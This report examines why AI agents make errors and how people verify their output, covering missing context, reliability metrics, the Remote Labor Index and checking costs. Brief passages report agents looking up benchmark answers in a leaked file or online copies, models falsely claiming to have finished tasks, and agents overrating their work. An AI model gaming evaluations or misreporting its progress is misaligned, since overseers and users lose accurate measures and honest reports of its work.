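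A question about Arizona election law shows how a model can give an outdated answer. If election staff cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. An earlier version of the law allowed five business days in federal elections. A newer law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, five business days end on the 10th and five calendar days end on the 8th, so a voter who trusted the answer could have missed the deadline by two days.

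All the models had low accuracy in Arizona, where the best reached only 70%. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which they attribute to differences between the models. Comparing models in this way can help diagnose an error. If every model gives the same wrong answer, the sources are the likely cause, but if some get it right, the information was available and the others failed to find or use it.

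The study chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed, so typical error rates are probably lower than those it found. It also asked each question only once per model and collected most responses through APIs.

### Facts in the context that the model does not use

A fact can be in the context and still have no effect on the answer. The best-known experiment on this is by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. For example:

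1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth message will say three hours. Its reasoning is sound given what it has read so far, and the answer would be right if nothing melted. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12, so the model has to drop its first answer.

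Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when the instruction came in pieces. By the end of a failed conversation, the models had received every piece, but they had made assumptions early, offered a full solution too soon, and then relied too much on it.

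These models are now old, but *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in the newer GPT-5.2 and in a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

Where a fact appears in a conversation also matters. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a way to make models more reliable in conversation, builds on the finding that models give too little attention to requirements stated in the middle turns. If a manager says halfway through a long exchange that a memo should exclude a subsidiary, the model may include it anyway. But conversation length can't fully explain the drop in performance, because Laban and colleagues saw it even in two-turn conversations.

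Models also leave out facts that they can supply if asked directly. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Only nine of the 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained that the signature could replace them. A voter who forgot the number and read one of the other five might think their ballot won't count.

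### Details lost in a summary

Compaction, which replaces an agent's long history with a summary, can remove a fact from its context. The agent has no record of what the summary left out, so it continues as though the summary were complete.

The risk of losing a detail grows with each summary. Suppose each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, such as a note that the July numbers were provisional. After five summaries, its chance of surviving is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The real odds depend on the detail, and the goal of the task is more likely to survive than a passing remark.

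An agent can also misrepresent the documents it retrieved when it summarises them for its own use, and Sinha and colleagues list cases of this. The summary may then contain a false statement, not just leave something out. The agent may still reason correctly from it in later steps, and the final document will look just as sound. Sinha and colleagues give no rate for either kind of error.

Some users protect important facts by keeping them in files outside the conversation. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up for mathematics and machine-learning research in which the agent maintains a file of instructions, a running report and a to-do list. The agent rereads the instructions at the start of every session. The longest session without human help lasted over 20 hours. This shows that long runs are workable with such files, but the study did not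 compare runs with and without them, so their benefit is unmeasured.

### Ambiguous requests and questions the agent does not ask

"Q3" can mean July to September or the third quarter of a company's financial year. When a manager asks an agent for a memo about Q3, the agent can ask which period the manager means, state its assumption in the memo, or choose one silently. If it silently chooses the wrong one, every number in the memo may be correct but cover the wrong period.

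Liu and colleagues express the problem as a sum over the possible meanings of a request:

chance of a response = sum over meanings of (chance of the response, given the meaning) × (chance of the meaning, given the conversation)

Suppose 70% of people who type a certain request mean the calendar quarter and 30% mean the financial one. Suppose also that the agent carries out a clear request correctly 95% of the time. If it always assumes the calendar quarter, it satisfies 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, of users. An agent that made the same assumption but never made errors would still satisfy only 70%. Asking users which quarter they mean would raise the first agent's rate to 95%.

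Agents don't always ask for missing information. Laban and colleagues found that models often asked for details in trial runs, but still tended to commit to an answer too early in the main study. Liu and colleagues see such early answers as a rational result of training, which rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones. A similar incentive leads models to guess at birthdays. Asking can also delay the user's work, because an agent that stops to ask a question at midnight may not get an answer until morning.

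Zimmer and colleagues have their agent begin by asking about scope, limits and measures of success. The agent writes the answers into the instruction file and drafts a plan for the researcher to approve. After that, it should need help only if something unexpected happens or the plan has to change. This works for ambiguities that are visible at the start, but it won't catch those that appear partway through the work, such as when the agent opens a spreadsheet and finds a second set of totals.

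It is also hard to tell when an agent needs to ask a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels each point in a conversation by whether the user has revealed enough for an answer. Eight people audited the first version and found that it treated as essential some details that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. After repairs, the benchmark shrank from 504 conversations to 423. An agent that treated such details as essential would ask its user questions with obvious answers.

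### Why more text can make an answer worse

Giving an agent the whole drive, every email and all the meeting notes makes it more likely that the right fact is in its context, but it can also make the answer worse.

Part of the reason is that, for each new token, the model assigns weights to the tokens before it, and in the standard design these weights add up to a fixed total. Irrelevant text can therefore take weight away from the passage that matters. Anthropic's guide to context engineering uses the term "context rot" for models' tendency to recall details less accurately as the context grows.

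Irrelevant text does not always do much harm, though. In the retrieval experiment with 1,000 questions, replacing two of the five useful passages with on-topic passages that lacked the answer barely changed the results. Under one prompt, the share of exact matches among answered questions fell from 56.9% to 54.9%. An agent reads far more than five passages in an hour, so the effect could be larger in long sessions.

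Text that conflicts with the right answer is more dangerous. A larger set of files contains more drafts, forecasts and superseded versions. Glean points out that an AI tool may retrieve several forecasts without any way to tell which is final. If the agent sees both $41.5 million and $38.9 million, it has the correct total in its context but may pick the wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a benchmark by Zhang and Wu in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

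Retrieved passages also make models less likely to decline to answer, according to *Sufficient Context* (2024). When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Documents about the right company and quarter look like evidence even if they don't contain the needed figure.

Finally, the agent adds its own text to the context. In the conversations that Laban and colleagues studied, the models' early answers stayed there and influenced later ones. If an agent's first draft contains a wrong assumption, the second draft can therefore rely on it as it would on any other document in the context.

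### Whether missing context is the user's fault

The manager could have attached the right spreadsheet, written "actual results only" and mentioned the refund. On this view, the agent did what it was asked with the information it had, and the fix is better instructions.

Liu and colleagues argue that models get lost in conversation because of a mismatch between what users mean and what they type, and that larger models or better training alone cannot fix it. If a user leaves out a requirement, the information is not in the conversation, and the model falls back on what an average user would want. They also criticise the experiment by Laban and colleagues for simulating passive users who never correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas real users often would.

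Laban and colleagues, by contrast, think their experiment understates the problem, because their simulated users always end up revealing everything the task needs and real users may not. Nobody can settle this from simulations alone, because the answer depends on how often real users correct a model and how often they forget to mention something.

But training can help in the conversations in that experiment, because the user has stated all the facts by the end. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models from four families to respond to a piecemeal request as they would to the same request in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The limit that Liu and colleagues describe applies when the user never states a fact and the agent cannot find it elsewhere.

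Blaming the user makes even less sense when the user is asking because they don't know. An Arizona voter asking for the deadline to confirm a signature can't be expected to supply the law that changed it. The wording of the questions also can't explain why, on the same voting questions, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate English answers 89% of the time, while four of the other models did so only 61% to 66% of the time.

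A competent assistant also notices what is missing. The memo's superseded total came from a July file, and a quarter that ends in September cannot have actual results in July. A careful analyst would have seen the date and looked for a newer file. How much one can fairly expect of the agent depends on whether anything in view pointed to the gap:

| Missing fact | What could have alerted the agent | How to fill the gap |
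|---|---|---|
| The actual revenue total | The spreadsheet's date | Search the other folders |
| Which quarter "Q3" means | The term has two common meanings | Ask the manager |
| Arizona's current deadline | Election rules change often | Look for newer laws |
| The team's unwritten workaround | Nothing in the process document | Ask someone on the team |
| The September refund | Nothing in the accounts | Search the email or ask about unrecorded refunds |

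The refund is the hardest case for both the agent and the manager to catch. An experienced accountant might routinely ask about unrecorded refunds, even with no sign of one, and an agent could do the same. The manager may have seen the email in September but has no particular reason to remember it while reading a memo that never mentions refunds.

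## Reliability: how often agents fail and whether the failures can be foreseen

A manager who can't see that a refund is missing from a memo may still know from earlier memos how often the agent makes mistakes and on what kind of task. An average success rate measures only how often. Reliability also covers whether the agent performs consistently, handles small changes, and fails in predictable ways. Two agents with the same average can differ so much in reliability that one needs checking every time and the other only on certain tasks.

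### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so a small risk of error at each step matters. If each step goes right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps go right is p^n. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and corrects 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task with no errors left rises to 0.998^100, or about 82%.

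| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.8% (99% with 80% of slips repaired) | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes can therefore work five times as long with the same chance of finishing with no mistakes left unrepaired. But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. If it opens the July forecast instead of the actual results, it sees nothing unusual, such as the error message a failed command would produce.

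The formula also depends on the steps being independent, and they usually aren't. When errors cluster in certain tasks, they affect fewer tasks overall. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and have no risk of error, while the other half have a 2% risk per step. The average risk is still 1%, but the agent now finishes 57% of 100-step tasks without an error, because it completes all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones.

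An early error, such as an invented account number, can cause later ones. The later errors don't change how many runs are error-free, since the run already contained an error, but they do make its result worse. The formula overestimates how many runs are error-free if the risk of a first error grows during a run, which could happen as the context fills up and the model recalls earlier details less accurately.

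If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, an agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* used real freelance projects to test whether longer work is harder for agents. Success did not fall on projects that had taken human professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes, so this result doesn't disprove the assumption of constant risk per hour. It suggests that, across varied work, the kind of task can matter more than its length, although longer programming tasks do tend to be harder.

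### Two agents with the same average

One agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both would score about 80% on a benchmark that runs each task once, but running each task several times would show the difference. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

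| Measure | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All eight runs succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Suppose a manager gives two agents, one patchy and one erratic, the same 100 tasks every month. The patchy agent fails the same 20 each time. Once the manager knows which ones, they can assign those 20 to a person and accept the other 80 unchecked. The erratic agent also fails about 20, but different ones each month, so the manager has to check all 100.

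The patchy agent's weak tasks are also quicker to find, because one trial of each task is enough. The erratic agent has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row on any task, so a short run of successes is weak evidence that it can do the task reliably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, also argues that developers can work on failures only when the same tasks fail each time.

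The erratic agent is better than the patchy one when its work is easy to check. If a programmer has automatic tests for a piece of software, the erratic agent can keep trying until the tests pass, while the patchy agent would fail every time on the tasks it is weak at.

Few real tasks repeat exactly, so the manager has to judge whether next quarter's memo resembles the ones that went well. That is possible only if the tasks the agent does badly have something recognisable in common, such as depending on facts recorded only in emails. Consistent answers can also be wrong. If the agent opens the July spreadsheet every time, eight runs will produce eight memos that give revenue as $41.5 million, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

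### Twelve measures of reliability

The fullest attempt to measure reliability comes from a group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

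| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail or time out |
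| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | Accuracy when the same request is phrased differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent stays within set rules |
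| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and the group used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26. Dropping the faulty tasks mattered most for measuring predictability, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident.

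Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. The researchers turned off random token sampling where models allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

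Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan count 14 models in *New Paper*, their announcement of the preprint, while the conference version of the study has 15. That version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so three earlier entries must have dropped out. Its 15 entries include GPT-5.2 twice, at two settings. In late November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live version of the results, still had the same 15 entries and no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

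The final version also closed some loopholes in GAIA. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answers, and many had gone straight to online copies of the benchmark to look them up.

### How consistent the agents were

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months, accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1.

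These two scales are hard to compare, however, because even weak agents cope well with tool failures, which leaves reliability less room to rise. From the least reliable agent to the most reliable, the shortfall from a perfect score drops from 83% to 25% for accuracy, a cut of about 70%, and from 0.31 to 0.13 for reliability, a cut of about 58%. So reliability improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw scores.

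The consistency formula was corrected after the preprint. For a task with success rate p, the corrected score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The old formula gave 0 to every task with any disagreement between runs, so the published scores of 30% to 75% were the shares of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

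Over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on this measure and the patchy agent would score 1. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which also succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.85, closer to the patchy agent. This score implies that the agent had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks and either always succeeded or always failed on the rest. A user could therefore learn a good deal about where it fails, but its results on a sizeable group of tasks would remain unpredictable.

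An agent can score high on consistency by failing regularly, as the least accurate agent does with a score of 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that a large model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes it harder to compare records of different runs.

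Most agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to wording. The worst lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions. On τ-bench, rewording did little harm to most of the leading models, probably because only a few actions make sense in each situation. Several models did much worse with reworded questions on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to search for different things. A manager who gets a good memo from one request therefore can't be sure of getting a good one if a colleague words the request differently.

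Newer models broke fewer of τ-bench's rules. The most common violation for every model was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

If an agent could tell the manager which memos were likely to be wrong, the manager could check only those. Good calibration isn't enough for this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use its confidence to identify the failures.

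The relevant measure is discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed correctly than about one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. On the tracker, agents range from 54% to 75%, and the most accurate agent scores lowest.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved somewhat on τ-bench, though it was still no better than chance for most agents there. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Training seems to have taught models to estimate roughly how often they are right, but not to tell which tasks they got right.

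The tracker's headline figure for predictability is based only on the Brier score, which can hide this. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with 80% accuracy that always reports 80% confidence would get 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), or 0.84. The most accurate agent got 0.81. It and the next two would all have scored higher by reporting their own average accuracy every time. That average isn't available to an agent in advance, but a user can estimate it from a record of the agent's past work. For these three agents, that record would have been a better guide than their reported confidence.

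A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of new research, objects that the wording of the question can influence a model's stated confidence. This is a fair criticism of the method as a test of what the model could know. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask models for their confidence because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the internal probabilities, so asking is often their only option. The reviewer also points out that if some of the twelve metrics rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same quality more than once.

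Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages.

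### The Remote Labor Index

Unlike the Princeton tests, which use short tasks with known answers, the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that people had paid freelancers to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects from 23 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, including architecture, video, data analysis and product design. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

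Each agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare each delivery with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The share of projects that pass has risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

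Better models explain only part of this. The maximum budget per project rose from $30 for the first agents to $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticise each delivery and send it back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own work. A client who gives an agent a smaller budget or no critic may get worse results.

Early failures were often obvious. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and unusable files in 17.6%, with some projects failing in several ways. Later failures can be harder to spot. One project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client would have had to open the 3D file to see the problem.

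### What a 41% success rate means for a client

At a success rate of 41.3%, a client who orders ten projects can expect about four acceptable deliveries. The client can't tell from the rate which four will be acceptable, so they have to judge all ten. That is still much better than in October 2025, when a client had to judge 40 deliveries to find one good one.

The success rate also affects how far the client can trust a judgment. Suppose the client recognises every acceptable delivery and catches 90% of the faulty ones:

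| Best agent | Success rate | Deliveries to judge per acceptable one | Faulty share of what the client accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 40 | 80% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 6.3 | 35% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 2.4 | 12% |

With the same check, a much smaller share of the accepted work is therefore faulty when the agent is better, but only if the faults stay as easy to find. If the November agent's faulty deliveries look more professional and the client catches only 60% of them, 36% of the accepted work is faulty, about the same as in July.

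The index's evaluators also had an advantage over a real client because they could compare each delivery with a professional's finished version, which the client wouldn't have.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to evaluate agents' work and adjusted it until its verdicts matched those of humans on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliveries, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for comparing agents, but it is too lenient to decide whether to accept a particular delivery.

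A client may do better by learning which kinds of project succeed. Early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. If such patterns hold, an agent with a 41.3% average could succeed dependably at some kinds of work and almost never at others. The published results don't show whether an agent that succeeds on a project once would succeed again. They also count every rejected delivery as a failure, even one a client could fix in ten minutes.

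### Whether better models will close the gap

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability needs separate work, though some people argue that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that argument for a perfect agent, which always succeeds and so is consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence. But they think agents are too far from perfect for this to help, and that at the same level of accuracy it still matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time.

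Recent results support the objection. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A run takes a long series of decisions, so the models must be making fewer serious mistakes or recovering from more of them.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks, running each three times for a total of 63 runs. It succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were on one or two tasks, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks all three times (86% to 90%). If every run had been equally likely to fail, the expected share would be 78%. The sample is small, but the agent seems to have been accurate and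 fairly consistent.

In the Princeton tracker, the most accurate agents are also the most consistent. The top four for accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87 on consistency, and the others between 0.55 and 0.80. The study may also understate what current agents can do, because it used only one surrounding program for each benchmark, and the choice of program can affect results considerably. On *HAL*, a separate Princeton University leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 improved so much on one benchmark after a change of program and some corrections to the grading that the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

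The evidence that agents can recognize their own errors is weaker. The three most accurate agents on the tracker have discrimination scores of only 54% to 66%, lower than those of several less accurate agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but an agent can still sincerely believe it has finished and be wrong. Mythos 5.1 also accepts users' unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

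The accuracy an agent needs depends on its use. Princeton's comment to the standards agency suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that acts alone. For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that reliability would stop mattering as a separate problem only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

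This is a forecast, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents. The Remote Labor Index's rapid rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't settle it either, because those gains are weak evidence of how hard the last few percentage points will be. The best models haven't reached that stage on everyday office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

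## What checking involves and why it is expensive

When an agent's work may fall short of what an employer would accept, someone has to find out where. The verification burden is the time, attention and skill that users put into checking an agent's output and correcting the mistakes they find. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report that about three quarters of the Americans they asked in May 2025 checked AI output at least some of the time.

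### The steps of a check

For the manager with the revenue memo, a full check goes like this:

1. Decide what to check. The memo makes dozens of statements, and nothing marks the doubtful ones.
2. Find the evidence. The manager looks for the file behind each figure, and for any newer file that replaces it.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the statement and is the right evidence for this memo.
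4. Correct what is wrong. If total revenue changes from $41.5 million to $38.9 million, every percentage that depends on it changes too.
5. Check again, because a correction can introduce new errors, especially if the agent makes it.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI tools in regulated firms, found that people have to review all of a tool's output if it gives no indication of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Estimates that rely on hindsight understate the review burden by a factor of about 2.7, since reviewers don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. The saving also depends on the tool stating lower confidence when it is wrong, and many of the agents in the Princeton reliability tests did this barely better than chance.

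Even experts make errors when judging an AI system's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts rejected 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

### Supplying context, editing and passing work on

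Users also spend time giving agents context, such as the right spreadsheet, before the work starts. This prevents some errors, but it is separate from checking the finished work for the errors that remain. The 2.3 hours a week in Glean's survey were for supplying context, so they don't count towards the verification burden.

Editing also differs from checking. A manager can shorten a paragraph or soften its tone using only the text, but can't tell from the text alone whether revenue was $41.5 million. People often edit and check in one sitting, so someone who has spent 20 minutes polishing a memo may feel they have checked it.

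Users can also skip the check and leave it to whoever receives the work. BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and it made up an estimated 15.4% of all the work people received. Each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

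BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. In a company of 10,000 people, with 40% affected, that is $186 × 4,000 × 12, or about $9 million a year. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) points out that these figures depend on workers' own estimates of the time they lost. BetterUp also sells a remedy. The share of people who send workslop is unclear too. BetterUp says 53% admit to doing so at least some of the time, but Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports from the same survey that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The wording of the questions may explain the gap.

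In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One objected to doing "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another hated receiving documents with a note asking the reader to verify the AI-generated content, because the sender could have checked it.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft, accepts it without checking it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to save 28 minutes more, but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with, perhaps after acting on them.

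*AI Debt* (2026) compares this to borrowing. AI debt is the correction work that builds up when people produce AI-generated material faster than they check it. Like a loan, it can grow while nobody deals with it, but the work often falls to someone other than the person who skipped the checking, and sometimes to several people at once. If a manager skips an hour of checking and five recipients each do it instead, the company spends five hours rather than one.

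### Why checking has no clear end

Karen Feigh (2026), a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, gives three reasons checking is burdensome in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*. It is mentally demanding because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. It takes time because each error found starts another round of correcting and rechecking. It is discouraging because an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, whereas writing produces visible progress.

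The point about mental demand includes a claim about stopping. Someone writing a memo usually knows when it is done, but someone checking it has no such signal. A simple model that Lijo takes from the theory of search shows why. If there is an error to find, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Suppose κ is ten minutes, and the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the memo contains an error. After ten minutes without finding one, the chance that there is an error has fallen to 27%. After 20 minutes it is 12%, and after 30 minutes it is 5%. It never reaches zero, and each extra ten minutes removes less doubt than the ten before. The sensible place to stop therefore depends on how much a missed error would cost, which the memo can't tell the manager.

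Feigh also argues that checking is a different task from creating and is no easier. Part of the evidence is a review of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. These studies concern memory rather than effort, but they are relevant because a manager who had written the memo would probably remember that the July spreadsheet was a forecast, while one who only reads the memo has no such memory.

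### Rare errors and fluent text

Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people became four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one was cut from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. Most of the rare-target conditions had a target in 2% to 5% of cases. If the revenue memo makes 40 statements and two are false, its error rate is 5%, which is within that range.

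The effect may be smaller in office work, however. The shift was larger when researchers told people after every attempt whether they had been right, which rarely happens to someone checking a memo. Two of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, found no reliable effect without this feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished.

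Field evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added test cases to a breast-screening practice's normal workload. With these included, about 1% of cases were cancers, and the radiologists missed a larger share of them than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. In *You shall not pass*, people compared faces with identity documents and made more mistakes on whichever type of case was rarer, even when that type made up one in five cases.

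The closest test to checking an AI system's work is in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. People searched images for a target letter, with boxes from a simulated AI model marking where it was supposed to be. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. A better agent can therefore improve the final work while making its user worse at catching its remaining errors. Boredom may be part of the reason. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which fits Feigh's point about motivation.

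The evidence on fluent writing is less direct. Feigh cites research showing that people find text more credible when it is easy to read. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* applies the idea to language models, arguing that a coherent recommendation makes a doctor more likely to accept it uncritically and less likely to work out an alternative. This is plausible, but the review doesn't measure the effect. Even if fluency had no effect on belief, it would make checking harder, because fluent writing doesn't help the reader decide what to check.

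### Responsibility without authority

Feigh traces the underlying problem to David Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*. At the time, developers were building "expert systems", programs that recommended solutions to problems such as medical diagnoses. Woods analysed a hypothetical system of this type in which the user gathers the data, the machine proposes a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it.

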